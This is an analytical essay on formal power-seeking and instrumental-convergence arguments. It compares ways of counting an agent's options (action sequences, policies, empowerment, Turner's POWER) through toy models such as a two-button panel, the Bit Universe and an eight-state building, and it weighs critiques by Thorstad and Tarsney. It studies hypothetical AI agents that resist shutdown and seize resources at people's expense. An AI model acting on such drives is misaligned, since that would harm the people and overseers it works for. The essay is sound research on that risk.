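# Counting future options in power-seeking arguments: action sequences, policies and reachable states

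## The claim about keeping options open, and the terms needed to test it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as survival or resources, are useful for most final goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because achieving it helps with something else. Since about 2008, researchers worried about advanced artificial intelligence have used the thesis to argue that capable systems will tend to acquire power and avoid shutdown, whatever their goals. Many of these arguments also assume that a position with more future options serves more goals. Formal versions of this assumption count different things as options, and can give different answers even for a panel with two buttons.

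### From useful means to open options

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or tendencies that persist unless explicitly counteracted, including self-protection and resource acquisition. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It has a reason to resist being unplugged, because it could then play no more games. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, because these help with almost any goal. The same reasoning applies with little change to robots with other goals.

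Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that certain instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. For example, most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

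Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's definition. The first is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many aims, but Thorstad also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare, and so would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it. A count of options bears most directly on the first claim, and inferring the second from the first takes more argument.

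One explanation for why survival or money would help with so many different goals is that they keep options open. Bostrom's case for self-preservation is already about future actions, since an agent that is still around later can often do things then that advance its goal. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) applies the same idea outside AI, asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even with no bottle in sight, which the paper attributes to a general preference for being prepared and keeping one's options open. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalized the idea by proving that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available.

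The simplest argument for the step takes one line of mathematics. Suppose one position offers a set of options X and another offers a larger set Y that includes all of X. For any way u of assigning values to options,

max of u over Y ≥ max of u over X,

because whatever was best in X is still there in Y. This holds for every goal, with no need for "most". The word "most" becomes necessary when neither set includes the other. Say one move keeps three outcomes available, a second move keeps two different ones, and the agent can bring about any outcome it has kept. If each of the five is equally likely to be the one the agent values highest, the first move is best with probability 3/5 and the second with probability 2/5.

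Both versions require options that the agent can bring about and that its goal might rank differently. Five buttons that all ring the same bell do not give the agent five chances of a better result. The main question is therefore what counts as an option, and comparing the possible answers requires defining some terms.

### States, policies and lotteries

A state describes the agent's situation in as much detail as the model requires, and an action is something the agent can do in a state. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a table of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for each present state and action. Earlier history affects these chances only through the present state. Turner and colleagues begin with MDPs that have no rewards, then add a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. This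 lets them vary the goal while holding the environment fixed.

An action sequence is a list of actions fixed in advance, such as "turn left, then right", which the agent carries out whatever it observes. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, such as "turn left, then take whichever passage is open". Some authors use decision trees instead of MDPs. In a decision tree, a path runs through points where the agent chooses and points where chance decides, until it ends in a final outcome, and a policy is a contingency plan for the whole tree. Nuijten and de Vries (2026) point out in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* that papers on active inference, an approach that treats planning as a form of statistical inference, often use "policy" to mean a distribution over action sequences.

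Policies usually outnumber action sequences by a wide margin. With 10 states, 10 actions and 4 steps, there are 10⁴, or 10,000, action sequences. A policy that may also depend on the step specifies one action for the known starting state, then one for each of the 10 states at each of the three later steps. That makes 31 choices with 10 options each, so there are 10³¹ policies.

Each policy, combined with chance, produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Different policies can produce the same lottery. The reachable set is the set of states the agent can get to from its current state. Some definitions include a state if the agent has any chance of getting there, while others include it only if the agent can get there reliably.

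Open-loop measures consider only fixed action sequences, while closed-loop measures let later actions depend on what the agent has observed. Nuijten and de Vries illustrate the difference with a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. An open-loop planner scores "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" separately, and each carries a risk of failure. A closed-loop planner can also score "enter, then take the open passage", which may make the short route worth entering. Replanning after each observation does not fully fix the open-loop planner's problem, because when choosing its first move it still values the route as though it would later have to guess which passage is open.

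Policies have no advantage over action sequences in a world without chance, provided the agent knows how that world works. DTU Compute's *Lecture 2 handout* (2024) notes that an agent in a deterministic environment can work out in advance where each action will take it, so it gains nothing by delaying a choice. The 10³¹ policies counted above would then achieve nothing more than the 10,000 action sequences.

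### Two panels and a coin

An agent sits at a panel with two buttons, left and right. It sees the result of a fair coin flip, then presses one button. On a live panel, pressing left after heads or right after tails leads to place A, and the other two combinations lead to place B. On a dead panel, the buttons have no effect, so heads always leads to A and tails to B. In both cases, the final record contains only the place.

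The agent acts once, so there are two action sequences, left and right. A policy names a button for heads and a button for tails, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 policies. They produce these lotteries:

| Policy | Chance of A, live panel | Chance of A, dead panel |
|---|---|---|
| Left on heads, left on tails | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Right on heads, right on tails | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Left on heads, right on tails | 1 | 1/2 |
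| Right on heads, left on tails | 0 | 1/2 |

This gives seven ways to compare the panels. The last row of the next table assumes that the values of A and B are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Quantity | Live panel | Dead panel | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action sequences | 2 | 2 | Button presses the agent could fix before the toss |
| Policies | 4 | 4 | Rules that give a button for each face of the coin |
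| Reachable places | 2 | 2 | Places the agent has some chance of ending in |
| Open-loop control | 0 bits | 0 bits | Information about the final place in a button chosen before the coin lands |
| Distinct lotteries | 3 | 1 | Different probability distributions over A and B that the policies produce |
| Closed-loop control | 1 bit | 0 bits | Information about the final place in the agent's choice of policy |
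| Expected best value | 2/3 | 1/2 | Average value of the best available policy, over all the ways of valuing A and B |

The first four rows are the same for a working panel and a dead one. The number of reachable places matches only under the looser definition. If we counted only places the agent can reach for certain, there would be two with the working panel and none with the dead one.

The two control rows use mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the final place minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows what the agent chose. Each row gives the largest value that any mixture of choices can achieve. Empowerment, a measure common in robotics and artificial life, is a quantity of this kind. On the live panel, knowing which button the agent chose before the toss leaves the uncertainty about the place at one bit, so the difference is zero. If the agent instead chooses with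 equal probability between the policy that always ends in A and the policy that always ends in B, the place is still uncertain by one bit, but knowing the policy removes that uncertainty, so the difference is one bit. Salge and colleagues describe the same effect in general terms. A calculation that lumps different states of the world together can show no control even when one that keeps them separate does.

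The live panel resembles a physics example in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, in which a controller can leave a binary digit alone or flip it. On the live panel, left leaves the coin's result alone and right flips it. If the digit is random and the controller acts blind, the digit stays just as random. A controller that reads the digit first can set it to either value, which removes one bit of uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd also prove that each bit of information a controller gathers lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could have removed blind. A fair coin supplies one bit, and a controller that sees the coin can use all of that bit on the live panel.

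The three lotteries carry only one bit because they are not perfectly distinguishable. A final record of A fits both the policy that guarantees A and the two that leave it to chance. Three perfectly distinguishable choices would carry about 1.58 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 3. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) include this idea in their account of options in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, where they say that two courses of action should not count as different if they lead to very similar final states. They also warn that open-loop calculations tend to underestimate an agent's control significantly. The live panel is an extreme case, since its open-loop estimate is zero while its closed-loop figure is one bit, the maximum for two places.

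The count of three leaves out policies that randomise, which Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) allows. An agent that randomises at the live panel can produce any chance of A between 0 and 1, so it has infinitely many lotteries to choose from, while the dead panel still offers one.

For the last row, let a and b be the values of places A and B. At the live panel the agent can secure the larger value, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. At the dead panel it gets (a + b)/2 whatever it does, which averages 1/2. For any particular goal, the live panel is better by half the distance between a and b, so the panels are equally good only when a = b. POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues propose, is likewise an average of best attainable values over many possible goals.

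The whole gap comes from seeing the coin. An agent that couldn't see it would do no better at the live panel than at the dead one, because either button would give it an even chance of each place. Bostrom notes that in formal models, the value of information is the expected value of the best decisions made with it minus that of the best decisions made without it. For the coin, this is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

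Anyone who argues from open options to power-seeking has to say which of these quantities the argument relies on. Can a count that is equal for both panels support any conclusion about power, or can it do so only where chance plays no part? The record here contains only the place, but an agent might care which button it pressed or how the coin fell. Should those count as different futures? The comparison so far has been between whole panels, whereas an agent in the middle of a task chooses a next move. If one first move begins many plans and another begins few, is the one that begins more plans more likely to be the best? The dead panel resembles shutdown because nothing the agent does there has any effect, yet it has four policies and two reachable places. How much does an agent lose by shutdown under each way of counting? Finally, a coin falls the same way whatever the agent intends to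 do next. How do the counts change if the coin is replaced by someone who has seen the agent's plan and can respond to it?

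## Counting fixed action sequences

Action sequences are the simplest options to count because an agent can write one down before it starts. In a world without chance, they are also the only options it needs, which can be proved in a few lines.

Suppose the agent knows its starting state s₀ and a rule T that gives exactly one next state for each state and action. Then it can work out in advance every action that a deterministic policy would take. The first action a₀ depends only on s₀, the next state is s₁ = T(s₀, a₀), which determines the policy's second action a₁, and so on. After n steps this gives a sequence a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁. An agent that carried out this sequence without observing anything would pass through the same states as one that followed the policy. Conversely, every sequence is a policy that ignores what the agent observes. The best policy is therefore worth exactly as much as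 the best sequence, even if the goal depends on the route taken. Randomizing doesn't help, because the value of a randomized policy is an average of the values of fixed sequences, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

The agent does have to know where it starts. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes an agent on an infinite grid that can move up, down, left or right. If it knows its position, its four moves lead to four predictable squares. If it has no idea where it is, its choice of move carries no information about where it will end up. The equivalence also fails when outcomes depend on chance, as the live panel showed.

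Two well-known formal accounts of an agent's open options use fixed action sequences. One analyzes when an agent with a goal will take resources, and the other measures the agent's control without using a goal.

### Resources and the feasible set

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) try to express mathematically Omohundro's claim that agents with very different goals will acquire resources. They divide a universe into regions, each with finitely many possible states. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state. The agent also has a pool of resources. It allocates some or all of them to regions, and the actions available in a region depend on the resources allocated there. Actions can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. A technology can also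 count as a resource if the agent needs it to turn one material into another.

A strategy is a finite action sequence plus an allocation of resources at each step. It is feasible if the agent always has the resources its actions require. The agent's utility is the sum of a separate utility for each region, which depends only on that region's final state. The agent carries out the feasible strategy with the highest utility. Because nothing in the model is random, the agent loses nothing by fixing the whole sequence in advance.

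Extra resources never shrink the set of feasible strategies. Suppose a strategy is feasible with some starting pool, and the agent then receives an additional item. It can make the same allocations as before and leave the new item idle. Idle resources carry over to the next step, so the pool is never smaller than it would have been, and every later allocation is still possible. The item may also make new strategies feasible. It therefore can't leave the agent worse off, whatever the agent's goal, as long as idle resources need no upkeep. An agent that had to guard or cool its stock might be better off with less.

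The main results concern resources that the agent has to acquire. An action is null if it produces no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region in which every step returns all the resources put into it and at least one step produces something new. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate a cheap lunch with solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter than this example, because no step may leave the agent with less than it put in. Panels therefore qualify only if a single time step covers both building them and recovering the energy.

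A lunch is compatible with a strategy if it uses only resources that the strategy leaves idle or has already assigned to the same region. Lemma 1 concerns a strategy that takes only null actions in some region. Replacing those actions with a compatible cheap lunch leaves the pool at least as large at every step, so the agent can act as before in the other regions, which end in the same states. If the agent is indifferent to the region, meaning its utility never depends on the region's state, the two strategies are equally good.

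Theorem 1 follows directly. If an optimal strategy has a compatible cheap lunch in a region to which the agent is indifferent, then some optimal strategy takes resources from that region. Leaving the region alone may be just as good, but Theorem 2 gives a condition under which it is worse. Let u be the most utility the agent can get elsewhere without resources from this region. If the cheap lunch would provide enough resources for a strategy worth more than u elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

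Theorem 3 extends this to agents that care about the region. Let Δ be the difference in the agent's utility between the region's best and worst states. If the region's resources would make possible a strategy worth more than u + Δ elsewhere, every optimal strategy still takes resources from the region. For example, if u is 10, Δ is 3 and the region's resources would raise the value elsewhere to 14, the agent takes them. If Δ were 5, the theorem would no longer apply.

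Each of these results gives a condition under which an agent with a particular goal takes resources, without counting the goals for which it holds. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also say that most agents will have a strong incentive to take resources, but that is a judgement about how often the condition holds in the real world.

### The Bit Universe

The paper's closing example is a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region contains m cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit per region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a cell between 0 and 1. The agent gives each region a weight of zero or more and tries to maximise the weighted number of 1s at the end.

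Suppose region h has weight zero, while the other regions have positive weights and together contain at least m 0s. Then every optimal strategy burns all the bits in h, or all but one. Suppose two bits in h survive. If a 0 remains elsewhere, the agent could have done better by burning one of the two and using the energy to flip that 0 to a 1. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burned at least one bit outside h, because h has supplied at most m − 2 units of energy, too few to flip m 0s. The agent would have done better to keep that bit, burn one of the two surviving bits instead and, if the bit it kept was a 0, burn the other to flip it.

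A small case shows what happens as the agent comes to care about h. Let h hold 1, 0, 1 with weight w, and let the only other region hold 0, 0, 0 with weight 1. The agent starts with no energy. Its best results are:

| Weight on h | Region h at the end | Other region at the end | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/2 | X, X, X | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 1, X, 1 | 1, 1, X | 2w + 2 |
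| More than 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, X, X | 3w + 1 |

Region h never keeps its original arrangement. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a similar general result, that for any positive weight, at most one 0 remains in h. They ask the reader to imagine that humans live there. They argue that the agent is unlikely to satisfy human preferences, because those preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

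That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the agent values only 1s. The general model allows any utility function over a region's states. Suppose the agent instead assigns a value c to h staying as 1, 0, 1, and zero to every other arrangement of h. If it leaves h alone, it can still burn one 0 in the other region to flip another, for a total of 1 + c. If it burns everything in h, it gets 3. So it leaves h alone when c is above 2 and burns it when c is below 2. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, since u is 1, Δ is c and the energy in h is enough to produce a result worth 3 elsewhere.

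### Thorstad's objections

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that this model does little to support the claim that AI systems will disempower humanity. Thorstad considers it already obvious that an agent indifferent to people will treat them badly, and gives the example of grinding coffee beans every morning with little care for their welfare. Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly agree. They expect their theorems to seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's arguments obvious, and say they want to formalize the idea rather than surprise readers.

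Theorem 3 matters more, because it covers agents that do care. Thorstad objects that the theorem is about trade-offs, and that most agents can and should sometimes move resources from one place to another. The argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that an agent is likely to find a transfer that would permanently disempower humanity and judge it worth making. The theorem doesn't establish this, because an agent that took a single unit of energy and then left the region alone for good would satisfy its conclusion.

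Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain how much an indifferent agent would take. In their model, it acts in every region at once, so collecting resources in one place doesn't slow it down elsewhere, and it takes whatever brings a net gain. They estimate that a square metre of land on Earth receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. A sceptic would therefore have to argue that collecting Earth's energy would use more resources than it yielded, not just that space contains far more energy. This is a good argument about indifferent agents, but it gives no reason to expect real systems to be indifferent, or close to it.

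The trade-offs also look harsher in Thorstad's version of the Bit Universe than in the original. In Thorstad's version the agent can burn only 1s, so it must destroy at least one 1 for every 1 it adds. In the original it can also burn 0s, and in the middle row of the table the number of 1s rises from two to four without the agent destroying any. The original agent often uses up what it regards as waste, and the danger is that people may value it.

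Thorstad also objects that the threat may be easy to fix, since designers could give the agent bounded utilities, make it averse to risk or forbid certain acts. Bounding utilities would do little in this model, because every set is finite and so every utility function already has a bound. A tighter bound would protect a region only if it kept the possible gains elsewhere small compared with Δ. Risk aversion would also do little, because it changes how an agent ranks gambles and the model contains none. Forbidding acts would work, since designers could remove the offending strategies from the feasible set, but they would need to know which ones to remove.

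Thorstad also suggests that the agent could estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act non-catastrophic, then multiply the act's utility by γ. An act with γ = 0.01 would still score higher than a harmless alternative worth less than a hundredth as much. The agent could instead ignore any act whose γ falls below a threshold. This avoids that problem, but the region's safety still depends on the agent's estimates.

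To protect the human region h, designers need a utility function that values the right arrangement, rather than one that just gives h a large weight. Thorstad points out that an agent with a large weight on h would move resources into that region, which isn't obviously bad. But in the table, a large weight gives h three 1s whether or not its inhabitants wanted them.

On whether designers can supply such a function, Thorstad notes that existing AI systems can reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements, and that the theorems don't support the claim that human preferences are too complicated for machines to model. He also finds it odd to imagine an agent wise enough to overpower humanity but with values as crude as a count of 1s. This is a fair criticism of the Bit Universe, but it has less force against the three theorems, which allow the agent's utility for a region to be arbitrarily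 subtle, as long as utilities add up across regions and depend only on final states. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the danger could be avoided either by choosing a goal with the right incentives or by not building powerful maximisers at all. The two sides mostly disagree about how hard it would be to choose such a goal, which a theorem about feasible strategies can't settle.

### Control without a goal

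The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model needs a goal before it can rank its strategies. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure called empowerment that doesn't need one. The idea came partly from the board game Othello, where players value "mobility", the number of moves open to them. A player who doesn't know what to do can still try to keep more moves available. Empowerment extends this idea to any agent with sensors and a means of acting.

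The definition treats the agent as if it were sending itself a message. The agent chooses a sequence of n actions, the world turns that sequence into some later state, and the agent's sensor picks up the result. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information about the sequence that could reach the sensor:

E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ).

Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions starting at time t, Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading n steps later, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum runs over every way of assigning probabilities p(aⁿ) to the sequences. Written out in full, the mutual information is

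I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ) = Σ p(s | aⁿ) p(aⁿ) log₂ [p(s | aⁿ) / p(s)],

where the sum covers all sequences and sensor readings, and p(s) is the overall probability of reading s.

This formula depends on the world only through the probabilities p(s | aⁿ), which describe how action sequences affect the sensor. It contains no reward function, so there is nothing to average over goals. It also doesn't depend on how the agent actually behaves, because it takes the maximum over every way the agent could choose sequences. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (2025) still defines n-step empowerment this way.

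Fixing sequences in advance also makes the calculation much simpler, because researchers can treat a whole sequence as a single action. Letting the agent react along the way makes no difference in a known world without chance. Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that it would make little difference in most scenarios, while greatly increasing the computation.

In a deterministic world, empowerment depends only on how many end states the agent can tell apart. Each action sequence leads to exactly one sensor reading, so the mutual information between sequence and reading equals the uncertainty about the reading before one knows the sequence. That uncertainty is greatest when all N reachable readings are equally likely, which the agent can arrange by picking one sequence for each reading and choosing among them with equal probability. Empowerment is then log₂ N bits. Policies reach the same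 states as fixed sequences in such a world, so they give the same N.

Empowerment doesn't take goals into account. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent maximising it therefore won't seek out a low-empowerment state, even if somebody wants the agent to reach that state. A large N means that many results are available, but not that any of them is worth having.

### Many sequences, few results

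Log₂ N can be far smaller than the logarithm of the number of sequences. Klyubin and colleagues consider an agent on an open grid that can move in four directions or stay put. It has 5ⁿ sequences of n actions, but they lead to only 2n² + 2n + 1 different cells because many sequences end in the same place. For example, moving left then forward leads to the same cell as moving forward then left. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences and 61 cells.

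Obstacles reduce the number of cells without changing the number of sequences. An agent that tries to move into a wall or an immovable box simply stays where it is, but the attempt still counts as an action. With a sensor that reports only the agent's position, the figures for five steps are:

| Surroundings | Sequences | Reachable cells | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 bits |
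| Immovable box in the most obstructive position | 3,125 | 58 | 5.86 bits |
| Walls on all four sides | 3,125 | 1 | 0 bits |

The walled-in agent has as many action sequences as the free one, but no control over where it ends up. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, Klyubin and colleagues consider measuring an agent's influence by counting its actions, but point out that different actions can have the same result. They suggest treating actions with the same effect on the sensor as one "logical" action.

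Empowerment also doesn't depend on how many sequences lead to each result. In an experiment on estimating empowerment, Salge and colleagues compared worlds with ten possible end states. In one world, each state was the result of 10% of sequences, while in another, a single state took 91% and the other nine took 1% each. Empowerment is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, in both, because an agent that knows where its sequences lead needs only one for each state. By the paper's formula, an agent that tried 50 sequences at random would find almost all ten states in the first world, but only about 4.6 on average in the second.

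The same distinction applies to Benson-Tilsen and Soares' feasible set. Adding a thousand strategies that all end in the same final state as an existing one does not change the best achievable utility. Their second theorem requires the region's resources to make possible a result the agent values more, and a single new strategy is enough for that.

Counting results can also fail, depending on how far ahead the agent looks and what its sensor records. In a maze of 100 squares, an agent can reach between 11 and 46 squares within five steps, depending on where it starts, so empowerment distinguishes central squares from dead ends. Salge and colleagues note that with 100 steps the agent can reach every square from every other, so empowerment is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, everywhere. The agent then has no reason to prefer one square to another. A sensor that recorded every past action would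 cause the same problem, because each action sequence would count as a different result. The walled-in agent would then score 11.6 bits over five steps, the same as an agent on the open grid.

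## Counting what policies can bring about

An agent boxed in by walls still has all 3,125 of its five-step action sequences, so a useful count of options has to be based on the results of actions. Turner, Smith and colleagues apply this idea to policies by treating those that visit the same states with the same frequency as one option. They then discard options that are not the single best choice for any goal and compare the rest across goals.

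### From policies to visit distributions

Suppose an agent starts in state s and follows a policy π. Its visit distribution lists, for every state, how many visits the agent can expect to make, where a visit t steps from now counts as only γᵗ of a visit. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and the distant future matters more as γ gets closer to 1. In symbols,

f(π, s) = Σ γᵗ E[e(sₜ)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

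where e(sₜ) is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in at step t and a 0 for every other state.

A policy's value under a reward function is each state's reward multiplied by the expected number of visits to that state, summed over all states. Two policies with the same expected visits to every state therefore have the same value under every reward function, so Turner and colleagues count them once.

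The paper's running example has eight states, which we can picture as a small building. From the start, the agent can enter a terminal state, which it can never leave, or go through a gate on the left or right. Each gate opens onto two rooms, and the agent can enter either one first. On the right, it can stay in either room or cross to the other. On the left, it can stay in the lower room or cross to the upper one, but from the upper room it must go directly to the lower one.

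The agent has three options at the start, two at each gate, two in the lower left room and two in each right-hand room. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 policies, but many differ only in what the agent would do in places it never visits. For example, all policies that enter the terminal state have the same visit distribution, whatever actions they specify for the rooms. From the start there are only 11 different visit distributions: one through the terminal state, four on the left and six on the right.

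Some of the 11 can never be the single best choice. Take a policy that alternates between the two right-hand rooms. If one room has a higher reward, the agent does better to go there and stay, and if the rewards are equal, alternating only ties. A visit distribution is non-dominated if, for some reward function and discount rate, it is strictly better than every other one available. Five of the 11 pass this test:

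- entering the terminal state
- going straight to the first right-hand room and staying
- going straight to the second right-hand room and staying
- going straight to the lower left room and staying
- going to the upper left room first, then alternating

On the left, alternating passes because the agent can't stay in the upper room, so an agent that cares only about that room has to keep going back. Dropping the other six doesn't lower the best attainable value for any goal.

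All these policies are stationary, meaning they prescribe one action for each state, which the agent takes on every visit. This rules out some simple action sequences, such as staying in a right-hand room for three steps and then crossing to the other for good. The restriction doesn't lower the maximum reward the agent can get. Whenever it returns to a state, it faces the same possible futures as before, with every later reward scaled down by the same factor, so an action that was best the first time is still best. There are infinitely many ways to mix staying and crossing on the right, but under any reward function, going straight to the better room and staying there earns at least as much as any of them. This argument applies only when the goal adds up rewards state by state. An agent whose goal was to visit each room exactly once would have to remember where it had been.

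### POWER in the three regions

To measure how much a state offers, Turner and colleagues average over goals. Let V*(s, γ) be the most discounted reward the agent can get from s under a reward function R, and let D be a probability distribution over reward functions. Then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the average E runs over reward functions drawn from D. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent is already in s and can do nothing about it. The visits that remain add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns a total into an average reward per visit. Unlike empowerment, POWER needs a distribution over goals, but it doesn't need a fixed number of steps.

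One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with more POWER on average. How often an action is the right one is a separate quantity:

P(s, a, γ) = the probability that, for R drawn from D, some optimal policy takes action a in state s.

Suppose that under D, each state's reward is independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In the terminal state, the agent gets the same reward at every step whatever it does, so its average reward per visit is that state's reward. The state's POWER is the mean of that reward under D, which is 1/2.

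An agent in a right-hand room can spend every later step in whichever of the two rooms it prefers. Its reward per visit is then the larger of two uniform draws, which averages 2/3.

In the lower left room, let x be that room's reward and y the upper room's. Staying gives x per visit. Alternating gives y, then x, then y again, and so on, which comes to (y + γx)/(1 + γ) per visit. Since x is the same as (x + γx)/(1 + γ), the better of the two is

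(max(x, y) + γx)/(1 + γ).

The larger of x and y averages 2/3 and x averages 1/2, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 when γ is close to 0 to 7/12 when γ is close to 1. A very short-sighted agent does as well in the lower left room as on the right, because it cares only about the next step and can spend that step in either room. A far-sighted agent does worse in the lower left room than on the right, because each visit to the upper room must be followed by a step in the lower one.

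An agent at a gate also chooses which of two rooms to be in next, and the same algebra gives the gates the same POWER as the rooms worked out above. The three first moves therefore compare as follows:

| First move | POWER of next state, γ near 1 | Chance of being optimal, γ near 0 | Chance of being optimal, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 1/2 | 1/3 | 24% |
| Left | 7/12 | 1/3 | 29% |
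| Right | 2/3 | 1/3 | 47% |

When γ is near 0, only the next state's reward matters, and each of the three next states is equally likely to have the highest reward. When γ is near 1, almost all the value comes from where the agent settles, and there are two places to stay on the right.

These figures depend on D. A distribution that puts all the reward on the terminal state gives that state the most POWER. So no theorem can show that the right has more POWER than the left for every distribution. Turner and colleagues prove a weaker result.

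### When one option set contains a copy of another

Their theorems compare sets of visit distributions using relabellings that swap some states in pairs and leave the rest unchanged. One set contains a copy of another if such a relabelling turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. In the example, one relabelling swaps the two gates, the lower left room with one right-hand room, and the upper left room with the other. Every route on the left then becomes a route on the right. The right also has two routes that match none on the left, because the agent can settle in the room swapped with the upper left one.

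Two results hold for every discount rate, including the limits 0 and 1. The first is that if the visit distributions available from a state s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from a state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions over bounded rewards.

The second compares actions. Suppose the visit distributions available after action a in state s contain a copy of those available after action a′.

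- If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions over bounded rewards.
- If the agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by taking one of those actions, or an equivalent one, in s, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′ for most distributions.

If the larger set also has a non-dominated member outside the copy, the reverse statements are false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The right-hand side of the building meets all these conditions.

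A permuted variant of D assigns the same rewards to different states, and with eight states there can be up to 8! = 40,320 variants. Here, a statement holds for "most" distributions if, for every D, at least as many of its variants strictly agree with the statement as strictly disagree. The proof uses the relabelling to pair each variant that favours the left with one that favours the right. Different variants always have different partners, so those favouring the left can't outnumber those favouring the right.

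D can also put all its weight on a single reward function, so the results cover individual goals. If D instead draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution, shuffling the states leaves D unchanged. D is then its only variant, so any result that holds for most variants must hold for D. This is why going right beats both other moves outright under uniform rewards.

The definition gives every variant equal weight, whereas designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it may still be hard to pick out the variants that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

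A move can offer more options and still fail the copy condition. Suppose one move leads for certain to outcome X, while another lets the agent choose between two gambles on Y and Z, at odds of 60:40 or 40:60. The second move offers twice as many lotteries, but it contains no copy of the first move's lottery because no relabelling turns a certainty into a gamble. Suppose also that a goal values the three outcomes at 10, 9 and 0 in some order. If X is worth 10 or 9, the certain move is better, because neither gamble is worth more than 6. The gambles are better only if X is worth 0. The move with fewer options is therefore better for four of the goal's six permuted variants.

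In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Turner described the requirement for an exact copy as "pretty delicate". He suspected that changing one transition probability by 0.0001 would only slightly weaken the conclusion, but he had not yet proved it. The paper also says that irregular randomness can make its similarity condition hard to satisfy. Tarsney argues more broadly that results resting on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to instrumental convergence in Bostrom's sense, which concerns a wide range of goals and situations.

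### Where far-sighted agents end up

Copies are easier to find if only the long run matters. An agent that maximizes its average reward per step can ignore what happens before it settles. Turner and colleagues therefore replace visit distributions with long-run distributions, which give the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. From the start of the building there are six. In four of them, the agent spends all its time in a single state, which is the terminal state, the lower left room or one of the two right-hand rooms. In the other two, it splits its time evenly between the two left-hand rooms or between the two right-hand rooms.

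The paper's main theorem compares two sets of long-run distributions, X and Y. Suppose Y contains a copy of X, and no state that appears in X or Y also appears in any other non-dominated long-run distribution. Then for most distributions over rewards, Y is at least as likely as X to contain an optimal choice. If Y also has a non-dominated member outside the copy, the same claim with X and Y swapped is false. A corollary is that, for any state where the agent could stay forever, average-optimal policies tend to settle elsewhere if the agent could also stay forever in some other state. The paper's claims about shutdown rest on this corollary, and they depend on how many different final states the model includes.

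"Most" in the theorem can mean fewer than half of all cases. Suppose one of the eight states in the building has a reward of 10, another has a reward of 6, and the rest have 0. There are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to assign these rewards. Judged by average reward, the right beats the left in 22 of them and loses to it in 17. In the other 17, either the terminal state beats both sides or every option is worth 0. The theorem holds because 22 is more than 17, but the right wins outright in only 39% of cases.

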